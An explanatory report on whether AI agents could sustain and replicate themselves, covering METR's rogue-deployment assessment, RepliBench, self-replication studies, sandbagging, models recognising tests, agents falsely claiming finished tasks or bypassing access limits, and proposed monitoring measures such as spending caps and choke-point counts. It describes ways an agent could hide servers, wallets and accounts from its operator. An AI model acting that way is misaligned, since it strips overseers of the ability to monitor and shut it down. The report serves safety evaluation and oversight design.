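David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining himself as a malicious version of its model Claude. He found that an agent might be able to set up only enough unwatched compute to run about one copy of a frontier model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). He expected the company to catch it within a few days, or at most weeks. By then it might have planted a few weaknesses to exploit later, but the company would probably find and reverse most of them.

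Poor judgement limited the agents more than a lack of technical skill did. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were bad at staying hidden. Some disguised suspicious commands in a code that the AI systems monitoring them could easily read, which made the commands stand out. Rein wrote descriptions of 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways to evade Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart. To survive an investigation, an agent would have to keep its access working, start backups, communicate with them and leave records that were consistent with each other, and a single mistake could expose the whole deployment.

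They were no better at making money. 80,000 Hours mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to earn as much as it could. It earned nothing in any of the four runs. An agent with no surplus has a *b* of zero unless it steals what it needs.

METR had unusually good access, but any of the companies could have withdrawn silently, and they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions. These limits matter more for comparing companies than for the finding that agents couldn't withstand a serious shutdown effort, because that finding rests on weaknesses METR could observe directly.

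That finding applies to models from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026 but had not published a second report by early December. Its work since has been narrower. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot test in October found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has fixed. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low.

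Meanwhile, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research and development, and that those abilities were getting harder to measure. Skill at staying hidden may not have improved as fast, because an agent gets much less feedback on it than on writing code. Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the assessment, is wary of predictions in either direction. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve their successors will suddenly produce much more capable ones.

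## Tests of the ability to acquire resources and keep running

Since 2023, researchers have tested parts of self-sustenance, such as whether agents can open a cloud account, install a model on a new machine or persuade somebody to send money. These tests usually take place in a controlled environment, with most of what the agent needs provided. Agents have become much better at these tasks, but few tests have required them to complete all the steps in sequence, with real customers and bills to pay.

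### The 2023 pilot

When Kinniment and colleagues defined ARA in 2023, they also ran a small pilot test of it. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent one attempt at 12 tasks. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. Harder tasks included installing an open-weight model on a rented server, writing a script to restart the agent whenever it stopped, and tricking a student into giving up their university login with a phishing email. Kinniment and colleagues thought all 12 tasks were easier than ARA itself, so an agent capable of ARA should have passed most or all of them.

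The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student who had volunteered. It then built an unconvincing copy of the login page and tried to register for web hosting with a made-up email address, although it had a real one. In the restart task, the Claude agent guessed wrongly where its own program was stored. To test its script, it then issued a command that would have shut it down if its program had been running on that machine.

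Human overseers intercepted actions that would have affected outsiders and gave the model invented results instead. They also overrode refusals. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, they changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan, and the model carried on. The overseers made ten such edits in the phishing run. The pilot therefore measured what the models were able to do and gave almost no information about what they were inclined to do.

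It was also weak evidence about later models. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although its extra training was meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, not better at copying itself or making money. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results couldn't rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested for what it called self-proliferation. Its model Gemini 1.0 could complete only a few of the key steps, according to Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

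### From a fault tree to 86 tasks

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a much larger set of tests. It adapts fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. They start with the failure, such as an overheating reactor, list what would have to go wrong to cause it, and keep splitting each cause into smaller ones. In RepliBench, the failure is an agent copying itself across the internet without human help. AISI's *RepliBench* announcement lists four abilities this would require.

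| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money or compute for new copies | Sign up for an Amazon cloud account, including email and text-message verification |
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Send a model's weights to another server past security measures of various strengths |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new machines | Make a copy on another machine that can do the same task in turn |
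| Persistence | Keep its access to the machines and stay out of human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines |

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in total, and tested five models.

This structure makes a failure more informative than a success. If an agent needs all four abilities, its chance of replicating can't be higher than its chance of succeeding in its worst domain:

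*P*(all four) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄)

A developer can therefore use a very low score in one domain as evidence that a model is safe to release, which is partly why AISI designed the tests. High scores in every domain don't prove that a model is unsafe, because it might still fail to combine the steps.

The argument from failure holds only if the tree includes every route to each ability. An agent that can't fool an identity check might still accept cryptocurrency or find a person to open an account for it. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need the second domain, because it can download its weights.

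### What the models could do in 2025

Black and colleagues scored the models by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

This is a lenient measure. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

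The result reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%. If an agent had to pass four stages at that rate, with one attempt at each, it would succeed in about one in 50,000 runs. With ten attempts at each stage, it would succeed in about one in 16. The real chance depends on whether the agent can try again after it fails. It can correct a faulty script as often as it likes, but a bank that spots a forged identity card will probably refuse to consider another.

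The models did best on tasks with clear instructions and well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size, handle cryptocurrency and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. None passed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity card. Some models tried to draw the card with basic graphics software. AISI expected later models to do much better on this check, because image generators had improved since the test.

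AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models were strongest at obtaining compute and money, and weakest at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

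Models did well on tests of obtaining money, although most real agents lose it. A model can score well on these tests by setting up a wallet, using a payment service or persuading a simulated person to pay, none of which requires finding a customer who wants something and will buy again. The scores are better evidence that an agent could spend money on compute than that it could earn the money.

### How far general ability has advanced

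Models have improved a great deal since summer 2025, and METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

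*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks, 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours and 96% of the time on one-hour tasks.

In March 2025, METR's first paper on time horizons reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in RepliBench. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, found horizons of up to 27 hours, more than 30 times as long, on new, harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Many of the steps that the 2025 models failed, such as building a deployment that keeps running, are largely software work, so newer models would probably do much better at them.

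A 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can keep itself running. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, but even an agent that can do a week's work in an afternoon may have no way to pay for its server. Staying running doesn't require such ability, since a simple program can run for years without being able to do anything difficult.

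An average also hides large differences between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would therefore have helped with only some of its failures. An agent whose business depends on a task that the model always fails needs a different business or a better model.

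METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, and models do worse where success is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on its own employees' work than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, projected METR horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios depend on estimates of each model's score on METR's tasks, but a much smaller gap would still matter. Running a small business is more like the employees' work, because customers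 are often vague about what they want and slow to say whether they got it.

AI models handle long sequences of technical steps better than they used to. In 2025, AISI found that models still struggled with multi-stage simulated attacks on computer networks. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off.

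### Copying when someone else supplies the machine

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested copying from start to finish instead of in parts. They connected 32 language models, nearly all from 2024, to the same agent program and told each system to create a separate, working copy of itself on another device. The system had to log in to the device, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and start the agent program. Each system had ten attempts without human help, and an attempt succeeded only if the copy ran and responded to messages.

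Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. A 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer.

Some of the 21 systems that didn't make a copy in the study might have done so with more attempts. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and one that succeeds 26% of the time still has a 5% chance.

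Pan and colleagues contrast their results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found little risk of self-replication. But the systems Pan and colleagues tested already had most of what a copy needs. The target device was a virtual machine the researchers had set up on their own server, with basic software installed. Because their weights were open, the systems didn't have to steal them. Nobody charged for computing time or tried to find and remove the copies. The step the paper calls resource acquisition consisted of logging in to the device and installing any missing software.

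The study therefore shows that models from 2024 could sometimes replace a lost host if somebody gave them another one. It did not test whether they could earn the money for hosting, open an account or regain access after a provider removed them. In the population model for copying and removal, the Fudan systems had almost no setup cost because the researchers paid it. A copy with no income would last at a commercial provider only until its first unpaid bill.

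### Why a score can be too high or too low

Agents tend to score higher when a test uses simulated services. RepliBench simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, wherever possible. A simulated provider doesn't suspend an account over an unusual payment unless its designers include that rule, while real providers change their rules as they learn about new kinds of abuse. An agent that can open a simulated account may therefore still fail to keep a real one for a month.

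A model that refuses parts of a task can get a low score even if it is able to do them. In RepliBench, some models skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, and others stopped early despite instructions to continue. This matters if a developer relies on the score as evidence of safety, because anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. The overseers in the 2023 pilot avoided this problem by editing what the model had written. A developer could also give testers a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse.

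A model may also notice that it is in a test. Some models in RepliBench recognised the simulation and then refused to complete the task. In a later experiment, AISI ran an agent built on OpenClaw in an isolated sandbox, and the agent worked out which organisation was testing it despite AISI's initial countermeasures. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better in a safety test. The models could have been trained better or could have recognised the test.

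A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but by its 2025 report it had not caught one doing so unprompted. Its detection methods became less accurate on a complicated task that involved outside tools, perhaps because deliberate failures are hard to tell from mistakes. Sandbagging would be especially hard to detect in a test where an agent runs a business for months, because the agent has many chances to make mistakes.

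Cheating can raise a model's score if nobody checks for it. Some models tested on RepliBench, for example, claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which human reviewers then examine. In a test of earning money, an agent might exploit a bug in a simulated bank to add money to its account, so testers would have to compare its balance with records that the agent couldn't change.

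An agent could also make a profit by avoiding costs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. But an agent that obtains its data this way appears cheaper to run than it is, and could fail the break-even condition once the seller blocks the workaround.

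### Testing without the open internet

A realistic earning test needs strangers who can choose whether to pay, and an online business finds most of its customers on the internet. Testers have become much more cautious about letting agents reach strangers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests and changes to test design. AISI could then resume most of its testing.

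AI companies have themselves limited their models' internet access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

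These are sensible precautions, but they make it harder to test whether an agent can find customers. Testers can imitate a cloud provider fairly well because its prices and many of its rules are public, but to imitate customers they have to decide in advance what people want and how much they will pay. As with bids for freelance projects, an agent's profit depends heavily on how many people accept its offers. If simulated customers buy more readily than real ones, an agent that stays solvent in the simulation could go broke in the real market.

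Full simulation works better for studying dangerous behaviour. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the whole environment, so AISI could see which attacks GPT-6 Astra would attempt without putting anyone at risk.

### A proposal for a solvency test

A proposed test would give an agent a fixed sum of money, charge it real prices for everything it used, and continue until well after that sum would have run out. Testers would then remove the agent's supports one at a time to see whether it could replace them. The first part resembles Build or Die's platform but would also count human labour.

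Testers could avoid the open internet by using a closed marketplace where the agent and human freelancers both sell services. They could recruit a few hundred customers and give each of them real money. Since customers could keep whatever they didn't spend, their purchases would be reasonable evidence of demand, even though the testers supplied the money. The agent could spend its earnings only at simulated suppliers that charged the same prices as real ones. It would have to earn money, buy compute and move between machines in a single run, but it could not rent a real server or open a real bank account. Testers could give it a saved copy of useful web pages for research.

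The agent's starting money determines how long a test must run to be useful. If an agent has $300 and costs $10 a day to run, it can last 30 days without earning anything. If it is still running after that, the tester can't tell from its survival alone whether it spent its reserve more slowly or earned a little. The planned test of EcoBot-IV relied on the same kind of calculation.

Chance makes the run longer. Suppose the agent has an average surplus of $2 a day, with a standard deviation of $20. After *T* days, the standard error of the average (roughly, how far it is likely to be from the true value) is 20/√*T* dollars. For the $2 surplus to be two standard errors above zero, the test must last:

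*T* = (2 × 20 / 2)² = 400 days

Ten agents could provide the same amount of data in 40 days if their results were independent. But an agent could run almost that long on its reserve alone, so a 90-day test would be better. An agent with no income would stop on day 30, and one that earned half its costs would stop around day 60. But an agent that broke even would have only about an 11% chance of running out of money within 90 days. Testers would have to examine its accounts to tell it from a profitable agent. The average should include agents that failed early, because leaving them out would make the business look better than it was.

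Only agents that stayed solvent would go on to the second stage. Testers would remove six supports one at a time: staff help, the marketplace, the payment account, the operator's name, the server and the usual model supplier. They would restore each support before removing the next, so that they could tell which loss had stopped the agent. Substitutes, such as a second marketplace or another hosting company, would have to be available for the agent to find. Each removal would also have to last longer than the agent's reserve. Otherwise, an agent with savings might appear not to need customers.

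Removing one support at a time can't show what happens when two fail together. Testing every pair of six supports would take 15 more trials. Testing only the pairs that one company or government could plausibly cut off at once might be enough.

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The agent stops after about 30 days | It earned almost nothing in this market |
| It lasts longer, but its balance keeps falling | It can delay running out of money but not prevent it |
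| It covers its costs only with staff help | It depends on labour that it doesn't pay for |
| It covers its costs without help but stops when it loses its server | It meets the break-even condition, but the host is still a choke point |
| It moves to another server and keeps earning | It can replace a host, at least among simulated providers |
| It survives each loss alone but not some pairs | None of the six supports is a choke point in the test, but people could stop it by removing two together |
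| It survives by cheating customers or taking resources | It can support itself dishonestly, and its income is not evidence that honest work would be enough |

An agent that failed might do better with a newer model, different tools or a larger market, so testers would have to repeat the test as these changed. If an agent succeeded, its customers might have been unusually generous, or its suppliers easier to deal with than real ones. Testers could check for this generosity by repeating the test with new customers. They could make the suppliers more realistic by asking fraud investigators from banks and cloud companies to play the suppliers' security staff.

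In the main version of the test, the instructions would tell the agent to stay solvent, because the aim is to measure what it can do. A second version could tell it only to do good work, without mentioning survival. If an agent stayed solvent in the first version but let its money run out in the second, even though it could see its balance, it would have the ability to sustain itself but little inclination to do so unprompted.

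## Watching deployed systems for growing independence

Tests before release measure a model, but an agent's income, accounts and suppliers can change while its model stays the same. An agent that relied on its operator in its first month may have regular customers in its second and a spare server in its third, but its model would score the same on RepliBench, the set of replication tasks, in all three months.

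Some testers also now get far less time with a model before its release, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Holding back new models does not affect agents that are already running. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, but an agent built on one of its earlier models can keep looking for customers.

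*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An audit can estimate what an agent would do with a wallet and a second server, but finding out whether it has them requires monitoring it in operation.

### Four measures

The four measures below are a proposal, not an established standard. They build on the break-even condition and the count of choke points, and an operator could calculate them monthly.

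*I* = income from customers / running costs

*D* = reserve / daily running costs

*U* = value of resources obtained without approval / value of all resources used

*N* = number of parties that can each stop the system alone

The income ratio *I* excludes money from the operator, and the running costs include anything that somebody else pays for. *D* is the number of days the agent would last if its income stopped. For *U*, the operator can approve a category of purchases in advance, such as up to $50 a month of web searches, so that every small purchase doesn't count as unapproved. Stolen resources count at their market price. *N* falls as an agent becomes more independent, and at zero the agent has no choke point left.

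### One agent over three months

Suppose an operator gives an agent that fixes websites $480, a cloud server, an account with a model company and a profile on an online marketplace. The operator, the model company, the cloud provider and the marketplace can each stop the agent. If the marketplace bans it, though, the agent can keep running until its money runs out.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
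|---|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | $120 | $450 | $900 |
| Running costs | $300 | $300 | $450 |
| Reserve at the end | $300 | $450 | $900 |
| Income ratio (*I*) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Days of reserve (*D*) | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Share without approval (*U*) | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Parties able to stop it alone (*N*) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The change from month 1 to month 2 is ordinary business success and gives the operator no reason to raise an alarm. It still matters for safety, because the agent no longer stops if the operator forgets about it. The operator should therefore make sure that somebody is responsible for the agent and that the off switch works.

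In month 3, sales double again. Without approval, the agent has also spent $90 on a server at another cloud company, where it keeps a running copy of itself, and opened a profile on a second marketplace. Half of its sales now come through the new marketplace, which is just enough to cover its costs, so no single marketplace or cloud company can stop it. Only the operator or the model company still can, by cancelling its access to the model. This should raise an alarm, even though an operator who looked only at the money would see the agent's best month so far.

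If the operator had approved the server and the marketplace, every figure would be the same except *U*, which would be zero. The operator would then have given up two ways of stopping the agent in return for a more reliable business. That may be a reasonable choice if the operator knows what it is giving up.

*U* and *N* detect different changes. The marketplace profile was free, so it adds nothing to *U*, but it lowers *N*. If the agent had instead spent the $90 on advertising without permission, *U* would still be 20% and *N* would still be 4. The operator should ask about the advertising, but that can wait until Monday. An unapproved change that lowers *N* needs attention right away, because one more, such as the agent opening its own account with another model company, could bring *N* to zero.

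The operator can find the missing $90 with simple bookkeeping. The agent began month 3 with $450 and took in $900, and its approved suppliers billed it $360. It should have $990 left, but its wallet holds $900. This works only if the figures come from the suppliers and payment records rather than the agent, since an agent that hides a server could also hide the bill. Even then, the method gives only a minimum, because income paid into a second wallet wouldn't appear in the accounts and stolen compute wouldn't create a gap.

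A large reserve delays any attempt to stop the agent by cutting off its income, though having one isn't suspicious in itself. If the operator withdrew $690 at the end of month 3, the agent could run without income for 14 days on the remaining $210, instead of 60 days on the full reserve. Most owners of a profitable business would want to withdraw the money anyway.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
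|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bills and logs for the accounts it opened | Accounts the agent opened for itself |
| Model company | Requests, replies and usage on its own models | The agent's income, and its use of other models |
| Cloud provider | The customer's machines, processor use and volume of traffic | The purpose of the work, and machines elsewhere |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, how much and when | What the money bought, and whether a person or a program decided to spend it |
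| State | What companies report, or hand over on a court's order | Nearly everything else |

The operator and the model company have the most detailed view of an agent that uses a closed model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe reports, introduced in October 2026, that break down usage and cost by model, access key, and the user or service account behind each request. An operator who gives each agent its own key can see at once when one agent's use doubles. But the reports don't cover other companies' models, and nobody sends them for an open-weight model running on the agent's own server.

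Inside an AI company, one team can both see an agent and stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system fails. The system doesn't cover customers' agents, for which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists separate protections. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act, which took days in the case of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

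No one has a comparable view of the website-fixing agent in month 3. Each cloud company sees one ordinary small server, and each marketplace sees a seller with good sales. The payment records show both servers and both marketplaces, so whoever holds them is best placed to notice that *N* has fallen. If the agent uses cryptocurrency, the payments are public, but the names behind the addresses may not be known.

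People could learn more about an agent's plans from what it writes than from its bills, but this may be getting harder. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) similarly argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do.

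The finding concerns frontier models in general, not agents that run businesses. But it strengthens the case for measures that rely on bills, accounts and machines, because a cloud company's invoice is accurate whether or not the agent's written reasoning is. A capable agent might still get around them by using suppliers the operator doesn't know about.

Governments mostly depend on what companies tell them. Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't apply to a small business that runs an agent on someone else's model. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help the industry develop standards, not impose requirements on developers.

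### Customer checks, spending caps and identifiers

Cloud companies have more freedom than banks to decide whether to check a customer's identity. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

An identity check would have made it harder for the website-fixing agent to rent its second server. But governments are more likely to require checks for large rentals, and a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also exempt a server that costs $90 a month. It would cover an agent that rents eight data-centre processors at $480 a day to run its own large model. An agent on a small server usually has to call a model hosted by someone else, so the hosting company is better placed to check who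 the customer is.

Cloud companies also learn little from sign-up checks about what happens later. The operator in the example is a real person who would pass any of them. A company would learn more by checking again when an account changes, for instance when its bill triples or payments start coming from a new source.

A spending cap limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem. It would have stopped the agent that tried to scan DN42 long before its operator noticed the bill. The cap has to block further spending, not just send a warning. That agent spent about $270 an hour, so if the billing data had been eight hours old, it would have gone more than $2,000 over the limit before a warning arrived.

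A cap also slows copying. In month 3 the website-fixing agent has a surplus of $15 a day. If a new copy costs $500 to set up, as in the population model, the agent can pay for one every 33 days. With a cap of $20 a day and running costs of $15, it has $5 a day to spend on copies, so it can pay for one every 100 days. But a cap on the operator's card doesn't limit what the agent spends from its own wallet. The operator would have to build the limit into the wallet, or hold the key that approves payments.

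Payment firms can also act after the fact. The GENIUS Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, will require companies that issue dollar-backed digital coins to be able to freeze them when lawfully ordered to. It takes effect no later than January 2027.

An agent identifier is a code that an agent attaches to its requests so that others can find out who is responsible for it. Registration puts the code in a directory along with the operator's name. Each copy needs its own code, since otherwise a hundred copies would look like one agent. The directory also has to verify its entries, which the registries Hodge examined don't do. An agent trying to stay hidden won't register, so identifiers help mainly if most honest agents have them and suppliers are more suspicious of agents without them.

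The closest rule in force is in the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This rule is weaker because it tells a customer that the seller is a machine, but not which machine it is or who runs it.

### False alarms, privacy and cost

Agents that escape their operators' control are probably rare, so most alarms will be false even if the monitoring is good. Suppose a cloud company hosts a million agents, and 100 of them are expanding without their operators' knowledge. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and if each took 20 minutes to check, staff would need about 3,400 hours to get through them all.

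Asking the operator first would help a great deal. If giving the operator a day to confirm the purchase leaves 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, staff have to review 81 real cases and about 100 false ones. The improvement would be smaller if the fastest-growing businesses are also the slowest to reply.

Acting on a false alarm can ruin an honest business. Rogue agents are much easier to remove if cloud companies share lists of suspended customers, but a wrongly suspended customer then loses every account at once. Shared lists therefore need a quick way to appeal, and companies should probably limit them to cases that a person has reviewed.

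Reading an agent's messages raises a stronger privacy objection than adding up its bills. The website-fixing agent handles its customers' passwords and unpublished pages, and those customers never agreed to let a monitoring company read them. The four measures require only totals, dates and the names of suppliers. Even this information can reveal a lot about a small business, so an operator can reasonably collect more of it than a cloud company or a government should.

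Monitoring by AI also costs more than bookkeeping, which is almost free. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% of compute, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If the website-fixing agent spent $200 of its $300 on model calls in month 2, a 20% overhead would add $40 and lower its income ratio from 1.5 to 1.3. An agent that only just broke even would start losing money. But OpenAI was monitoring some of the most capable models in the world, and a much cheaper system would probably be enough for an agent that repairs websites.

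### How company frameworks treat self-replication

AI companies publish safety frameworks that say which model abilities would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with some kind of threshold for autonomous replication, and all later removed or downgraded it.

| Company | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: a threshold that triggered stronger safeguards | October 2024: a checkpoint that prompted more testing. July 2026: no threshold or checkpoint |
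| OpenAI | December 2023: part of "model autonomy", one of four tracked risks | April 2025: a subject for research |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: a threshold for acquiring resources and running copies on rented hardware | From February 2025: no separate threshold |

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) explains the 2024 change. Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It then decided that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", would not require ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards.

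That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but a weaker reason to have none. In 2024, Anthropic's autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Public models can now do much longer tasks, and the losses of today's AI-run shops and cafés suggest that a model can pass such a test without being able to support itself. The old threshold was therefore probably too low, but the changelog contains no argument that replication would be harmless at a higher one.

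Of the four thresholds in version 3.4, two concern chemical and biological weapons and one concerns the automation of research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", enough to carry out serious sabotage. That might cover an agent hiding inside an AI company, but not one that quietly pays its own bills elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use of the company's models than from use inside the company. Giving priority to internal use makes sense, since an agent inside the company is already close to the weights and a lot of compute.

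The research threshold has been hard to apply too. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress. In February, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It revised the definition in April and July and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". So difficulty of measurement isn't a reason to prefer this threshold to one for replication.

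Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI lists autonomous replication and adaptation among the areas that don't yet meet these conditions but deserve research. It was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, so the threshold covers some of the ways an agent might steal compute, but it doesn't cover an agent that earns its money honestly.

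OpenAI may again change how its framework treats replication. It was revising the framework in August, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites Astra's hacking ability and the breach, in which models acted outside the company's control, as signs of growing risk.

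Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold came closest of the three to describing self-sustaining agents, because it covered a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself. The February 2025 revision focused instead on whether a model could reason and hide its actions well enough to undermine human control. The September 2025 version also discusses models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down. An agent could become self-sustaining without hiding its actions or interfering with human control, if its operator let it open accounts freely and stopped paying attention.

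### Would self-sustenance make a good tripwire?

A tripwire is an ability that, if a model has it, triggers burdensome precautions the developer committed to in advance, including delaying the model if necessary. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes five criteria for choosing one. The ability should have a plausible way to cause harm, the potential damage should be very high, and the precautions should be hard to put in place. The ability should also be likely to appear fairly soon, and its description should be specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.

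Self-sustenance does well on the last two. The solvency test proposed earlier is the kind of demanding test Karnofsky has in mind, and models are improving fast at most of the work it involves, although they still earn very little. Self-sustenance could also plausibly lead to harm, if agents multiply faster than people remove them.

How hard the precautions are depends on the model. Stopping an agent that uses a closed model can be as simple as cancelling its account, which doesn't require a commitment made years in advance. Securing a model's weights against theft takes much longer to arrange, and it is too late to do so once the weights have been openly released.

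The damage criterion is the hardest to meet. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. If each rogue agent stole $100 a day, it would take about 274,000 of them to steal $10 billion in a year. In discussing fraud, Karnofsky points out that early incidents might lead banks to improve their defences before losses became very large. Self-sustenance would easily meet the criterion if it let a much more capable system survive attempts to shut it down, but then much of the danger would come from the system's other abilities.

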